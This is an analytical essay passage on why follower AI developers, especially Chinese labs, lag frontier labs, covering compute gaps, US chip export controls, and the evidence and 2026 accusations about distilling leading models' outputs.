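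Limits in the benchmarks can also make a compute advantage look less useful than it is. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses "meek" models, whose developers invest a constant amount in training compute while investment at the frontier grows exponentially. The frontier model's score approaches the 100% maximum first, and the meek model's score eventually does too. On Epoch AI's fitted curve for the ARC-AGI puzzles, going from an ECI of 140 to 150 adds 47 percentage points to the score, but going from 160 to 170 adds only about four. The ECI can correct for this only if there are tests hard enough to separate the leaders.

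### Can copied ideas make up for a tenfold deficit?

In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference. To catch up, they would need new ideas that help them much more than they help the leaders. He considers whether followers could get such an advantage by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. He thinks only the last clearly favours followers, and he doubts that even it would be enough to overcome a tenfold compute deficit.

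Ho expects leading labs to have the advantage in invention because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. He estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed scaling laws, modern language models and reasoning models.

Ho's evidence on copying is thinner. He cites an economic estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%. This suggests that knowledge spreads between rivals but falls far short of replacing a firm's own spending, though Ho admits that market value isn't directly comparable to training efficiency. His AlphaFold example also suggests that copying brings limited gains. RoseTTAFold, built by academics, may have used about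 half the compute of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, but it was also less accurate, so it doesn't seem to have been any more efficient.

I find his conclusion about overtaking the frontier plausible, but it doesn't settle whether publications shorten the lag. An idea can fall far short of making up a tenfold deficit and still save a follower months. If a leader and a follower improve at the same rate, then roughly

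lag in months = 12 × log(compute deficit) / log(yearly growth at the frontier)

where growth includes both more compute and better methods. Suppose, purely for illustration, that growth is tenfold a year. A follower with a tenth of the compute is 12 months behind. If copied ideas make the follower twice as efficient relative to the leader, its effective deficit falls to fivefold and its lag to 8.4 months. It is still a long way from the frontier, but it has gained more than three months.

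Ho's explanation for the steady lag also rests on a guess that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much. He doesn't have enough data on total compute budgets, and the gap in training compute has grown. His main spending comparison, between Anthropic and the combined total for MiniMax and Zhipu AI, leaves out Alibaba, a much larger company. He acknowledges that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could prove him wrong.

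Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that he is still surprised the closed models' lead hasn't grown, especially since mid-2025. Copying may have offset the growing compute gap, in which case copied ideas help more than Ho thinks. Lambert partly credits open developers' skill at keeping up on well-established benchmarks, so the lead could be larger on harder or less familiar tests.

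The trends for individual developers fit either view. scaling01 estimates that Z.ai (the newer name of Zhipu AI) gains 16 ECI points a year and Moonshot 14, about the same as OpenAI. Anthropic gains 18, or 25 if the trend includes Mythos Preview. Moonshot and Z.ai are keeping pace with OpenAI on much less compute, but they aren't closing the gap. Moonshot's latest advance also came from a much larger model, Kimi K3. scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, a little over half as many as Kimi K3. If that's right, Moonshot needed a larger model to beat Opus 4.8 on most of the tests Moonshot chose.

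### Export controls and the supply of chips

Chinese developers have less compute partly because the United States restricts what they can buy. The rules have changed several times, sometimes close to an important disclosure:

| Date | Change | Nearest disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China | 5 months before GPT-4 |
| October 2023 | The US tightens the rules | 7 months after GPT-4 |
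| April 2025 | The US blocks the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | 3 months after DeepSeek-R1 |
| Summer 2025 | The US allows the H20 again | 6 months after DeepSeek-R1 |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers | none |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins reviewing H200 exports case by case | none |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China, and the US restricts rented compute | none |

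The first export controls came between the Chinchilla paper and GPT-4, so for Chinese developers, any effect of OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 is hard to separate from the effect of losing access to the best chips. But the controls apply to new sales. Companies could keep using the chips they already had, so the full effect probably took a year or more to appear. DeepSeek-V2 tied with GPT-4 two months before Llama 3.1 405B came out, so the controls had not yet put the best Chinese developer behind the best open-weight developer not subject to them.

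Few H200 chips reached China, although the decision to allow their export looked like a large relaxation. Evertiq's *Trump approves limited Nvidia H200 AI chip exports to China* (2025) notes that the US government would take a 25% fee and that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the January rule also limited sales to China to half the quantity sold to American customers and required an independent US laboratory to test the chips.

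By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the companies held back after guidance from the Chinese government. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips, and it reportedly worried that chips passing through the US might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

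Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several major Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 more waited in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. So some of the shortage in 2026 came from Beijing's decisions rather than American export controls.

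An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1. At the speed Meta achieved, 10,000 H200s could repeat Kimi K2.5's training run in about 17 days. A run of GPT-5's estimated size would take a little over six months, and one of Grok 3's size nearly three years. A large Chinese company can therefore train a model like Kimi K2.5 despite a shortage of chips. The shortage limits how many experiments the company can run first, how many customers it can serve afterwards, and whether it can attempt a much larger training run.

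Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and nobody knows exactly how much they use this way. On 16 November 2026 the US moved to stop this with a rule limiting chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about five or six times what Nvidia would have earned from direct sales to China at the October quarter's pace.

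The Jefferies figure probably overstates Chinese use, since these data centres may have other customers. But it suggests that rented chips mattered more than licensed imports. Ho lists smuggling as another source. Rented and smuggled chips make it hard to tell how much compute a Chinese developer had when it tried to use a published method. An estimate based on legal imports alone would overstate the developer's efficiency.

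### xAI and Meta had the papers and the chips

If Chinese developers lag because they lack chips, an American follower that reads the same papers should catch up faster. The table compares how long each took to outscore three leading models on the ECI. The Chinese column uses whichever open-weight model did so first.

| Model to match | xAI | Meta | First Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
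| o1-preview, September 2024 | 5.2 months (Grok 3) | 18.8 months (Muse Spark) | 4.3 months (DeepSeek-R1) |
| o1, December 2024 | 6.7 months (Grok 4) | 15.7 months (Muse Spark) | 7.2 months (Qwen3) |
| o3, April 2025 | 2.8 months (Grok 4) | 11.7 months (Muse Spark) | 9.4 months (Kimi K2.5) |

xAI took a little longer than DeepSeek to pass o1-preview and about as long as Alibaba to pass o1. Its chips gave it no obvious advantage until o3, when Grok 4 needed less than a third of the time that Chinese developers did. xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. Sixteen days later Alibaba released the reasoning version of Qwen3, which came within two points of Grok 4 on about a hundredth of the compute. That hundredfold difference was enough to get xAI past o3 six and a half months before Moonshot, but xAI paid an enormous price for those last two points.

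Meta did far worse for most of this period. From April 2025, its best model was Llama 4 Maverick, which scored below o1-preview, and by early April 2026 Meta was almost 19 months behind the frontier. On 8 April it released Muse Spark, a closed model with an ECI of 155.1, which cut its lag to two months. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 twelve days later and was five months behind.

Meta could read DeepSeek's R1 paper and buy chips throughout the year between those two models, so access to the paper and access to chips can't explain why it went from far behind in March 2026 to close in April. Meta also hired heavily and started a new laboratory during that year, which seems a more likely cause. The new staff may have brought unpublished knowledge from the leading companies, so Meta's recovery could be an example of knowledge spreading without publication.

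The comparison rules out two explanations for a difference in lag, because all these developers could read the same papers and export controls didn't limit xAI or Meta. Many other explanations remain. xAI was a young company that started years after its rivals. Developers near San Francisco can hear gossip and hire each other's researchers more easily than developers in Beijing or Hangzhou. The companies also have different aims, and Meta's main aim may not have been a high ECI.

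The table is also somewhat unfair to the two American companies, because each had to match the leaders by itself, while the Chinese column takes the fastest of several developers. A different Chinese developer came first each time. DeepSeek was the quickest to pass o1-preview, but it did not pass o3 before Moonshot did. A typical Chinese developer was therefore slower than that column suggests, and the benefit of having chips could be larger than it appears from the table.

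Money can also limit a lab's access to chips, even when export controls don't. Export controls on China don't restrict Mistral, a French company with a much smaller budget than Meta's. Its closed model Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, almost eight months after o1-preview, scored 134.9 in Epoch AI's comparison, still below o1-preview. DeepSeek, working under export controls, had passed o1-preview in about half that time.

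## How much catching up comes from training on leaders' outputs?

Followers probably save a useful amount of compute by training on the outputs of leading models, but outsiders can't measure how many months this cuts from the lag. It also makes the effect of publishing harder to judge, because a leader usually releases a paper and the model it describes at about the same time. If followers then speed up, they may have learned from the model's answers rather than from the paper.

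### How distillation works

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a developer trains a "student" model to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. At each step, training lowers

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. The other method is to have the teacher write answers and train the student to predict each token y that it wrote, which lowers

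−log q(y)

Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 60% to "so", 30% to "therefore" and 10% to "but" as the next word. With the first method, the student trains on all three probabilities. With the second, it trains on one sampled word, most often "so". The two losses are equal when averaged over many samples, so a student can learn the same thing from written answers but needs more of them.

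Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal the information needed for the first method, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A rival has to work from written answers. It can train on them directly, and it can also use the leader's model to clean its data or grade its own model's work, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

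Training on a leader's outputs also gives a developer short of chips access to more compute. The leader's chips produce the answers, and the follower pays only for what it uses. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories have probably become very good at it for that reason.

### What a student model gains

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 as a teacher for several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's Anson Ho compares the results:

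| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A note in Ho's essay describes this as matching probabilities, but the training set was about 800,000 written examples (roughly 4 billion tokens), which suggests that DeepSeek used the simpler method.

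The student with 7 billion parameters beat o1-preview on both mathematics tests four months after o1-preview came out, but scored 24 points lower on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The smallest student solved most of the MATH problems, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Ho estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

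The saving on MATH is so large partly because the students learned to reason at length, which a developer could also teach through its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had R1's complete reasoning to train on, while a rival that distils a closed model usually gets much less of that model's reasoning.

Ho therefore looked for cases where the student kept about 95% of its teacher's performance across many kinds of tests. One was Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, where Lambert works. It beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. Another case was OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than their teachers. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time,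 though the mini models do worse on tests of factual knowledge.

One of these savings is in data and the other in parameters, and it isn't clear how either converts to compute. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute a broadly capable follower needs by several-fold, but less than tenfold. If compute and better methods together improve the frontier tenfold a year, as in the earlier illustration, even a threefold saving could shorten the lag by 5.7 months. But a company that already has good data and its own reinforcement learning would gain less from adding a rival's answers than these student models did.

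### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI began investigating DeepSeek with Microsoft soon after R1 came out, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. On 12 February 2026 it sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American labs, as Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) reports.

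Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said they had mostly targeted Claude's skills in coding, using tools and working as an agent. In September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it repeated the accusation and added Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

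| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million from May to July |
| Z.ai | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

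The two sets of figures cover different periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting the practice, so the real increase could be smaller than it looks. An exchange also isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Outsiders can't check the figures, and Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls on China.

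Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of their own customers' requests without telling the customers, and kept some of the answers for training. If that's true, a benchmark run through either company's service could have measured Claude instead of the company's own model. Anthropic doesn't claim that this happened to any benchmark. CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided the problem because CAISI ran the model on its own servers.

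In the most disputed accusation, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers complained there was no evidence for this. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

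Some evidence suggests that K3 learned from Claude's text. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. But we can't tell from this which version of Claude the text came from, or how much it helped.

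Fable 5 is an unlikely source for Kimi K3 because it came out only 37 days earlier, which left very little time to collect data, train on it and test the result. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) also reports doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Fable in time, but those doubts are based on the 15 days between 1 July and K3's announcement. 1 July was the day Anthropic restored access to Fable after a brief suspension ordered by the US Commerce Department, as Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* explains. In the sample of Moonshot's traffic that Anthropic later described, almost all the requests went to Anthropic's Opus models.

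China's commerce ministry said American accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no "factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Chinese officials were a little softer in private. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that at a July meeting they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

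American companies and officials have mostly responded to distillation with closer monitoring and threats of sanctions. In April a House committee approved a bill that would publicly list offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In a memo the next day, the White House promised to help companies share information and detect distillation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). In June OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions would be "on the table". The Commerce Department pointed to statements like his when Reuters asked about the issue in mid-November.

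### Why followers still need their own reinforcement learning

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

Lambert makes the most detailed case against the American view. Lambert argues that in reinforcement learning, the model being trained has to generate its own attempts at each problem, so a follower can't replace them with a rival's answers. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute. The follower can use a rival's answers earlier in training, to give its model a first set of good examples. This helps most when the follower enters a new field, such as the physics tested by the CritPt benchmark, where American laboratories are far ahead.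 After that, the follower still needs a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning to bring its model near Kimi K3's level.

Choosing a teacher model is also hard. Researchers have often found that training on a particular model's answers makes the student worse, and the best teacher is sometimes a smaller model than the strongest one available. Lambert concludes that distillation mattered more before laboratories scaled up reinforcement learning, and that its importance will keep falling. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes frontier models' outputs as a very efficient way to get a new reasoning model started, but says Chinese laboratories would probably not slow down much without them.

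A leader's model can still contribute during reinforcement learning by grading the attempts. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek had used Claude this way. Lambert replied that the number of samples was very small and that such grading is messy, so he doubts it helped much. His point about the number of samples has looked weaker since September, when Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek as it had in February, although it didn't say how many involved grading.

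CNAS thinks distillation matters more. It argues that if distillation weren't worthwhile, these companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error". This is a fair reason to think the companies expect to benefit, but leading models' answers are cheap compared with chips, so even a modest benefit could justify the effort.

CNAS also overstates the volume. Lambert estimates that the exchanges alleged in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of that would exceed the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 "by orders of magnitude", but by its own figure of 6.4 billion tokens for R1, a third would be 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek's share was also much less than a third. At Lambert's upper estimate of 25,000 tokens per exchange, it was under 4 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

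Measuring the gain directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results are ambiguous too. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which could be because coding and science skills are easier to distil or because Chinese developers put more effort into skills that customers pay for.

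### Separating the paper from the model

Chinchilla is the clearest case of a paper released without its model. DeepMind never gave the public access to the model, so whatever followers learned from Chinchilla must have come from the paper or from gossip. Meta clearly used the paper's advice, but there is no good evidence that this brought Meta closer to the frontier. The scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues also came without an available model, but GPT-3 followed so soon that we can't isolate the paper's effect.

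Open-weight developers could learn from GPT-4's answers without knowing how OpenAI had built it, so the 16 months they took to match it doesn't show how long they need when a leader reveals nothing. In an April 2025 paper that Reuters reviewed, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. Access to answers could be one reason followers matched GPT-4 in less time than GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published GPT-3's method.

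o1 falls between the two, since users could see its answers but not its full reasoning. The answers alone were of some use. By November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 of them and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

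OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning, and outsiders can't tell whether this is true. If it isn't, DeepSeek's quick success with R1 is good evidence that a follower could catch up without access to that reasoning. R1-Zero is some evidence that extraction wasn't necessary, since it learned to reason without human examples. But its base model could have learned something from text that OpenAI's models had written, whether DeepSeek collected it deliberately or found it on the web.

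The effect of training on outputs is hardest to isolate for R1, because DeepSeek released the paper, the weights and the model's full reasoning together. The small Qwen models trained on R1's outputs show that the outputs were valuable on their own. Alibaba's Qwen3 caught up with R1 three months later and could have benefited from the paper, the weights or the outputs.

### Restricted models as a test

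Since April 2026 some leading models have been available only to selected users, which should help separate the two effects. If followers depend heavily on leaders' outputs, they should take longer to match these models than public ones. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April without opening it to the public, and later restricted Mythos 5 too. The company says it has seen no attempts to distil either model.

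No one seems to have published a measurement of this. None of the lag estimates that Epoch AI lists up to October 2026 separates restricted models from public ones. It may also be too early to measure. If followers take as long as they did to match o3 and GPT-5, which were both public, they will match Mythos Preview between mid-December 2026 and mid-January 2027. scaling01 forecasts March 2027, a couple of months later, but past waits have varied by more than that.

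General ability isn't a very good test here, because Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about two months after Mythos Preview, and scaling01 estimates that Fable 5 is only one ECI point weaker. For most of the period, followers have therefore been able to train on the outputs of a model nearly as capable as Mythos Preview.

Hacking ability is a better test because Fable has stronger safeguards against hacking requests. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distil Fable's cyber skills, gave up, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with an average of four months for general ability. Effective safeguards could explain the longer lag, but other explanations are just as plausible, since earlier open-weight models had similar cyber lags before these restrictions could have had much effect.

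A company that has never sent Claude a request may still have learned from it indirectly. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a leader's skills, others can distil them from that developer's model.

From November 2026, the new limits on rented chips also complicate the test. Lin reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, was running late and might not appear until 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Lin that losing access to leaders' outputs would mainly slow the updates a company makes between major models, while losing rented chips would mainly delay the major models themselves. If he's right, the delay to GLM-5.5, a major model, looks more like the result of a chip shortage than of lost access to leaders' outputs.

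Another clue would be which companies slow down if access to the best models is restricted. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that restrictions would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories more than big technology companies, which have plenty of data of their own. By that reasoning, Moonshot and Z.ai should fall behind Alibaba. But Anthropic attributes far more exchanges to Alibaba than to any other company, so Alibaba either depends on distillation more than this prediction assumes or was collecting answers it didn't need.
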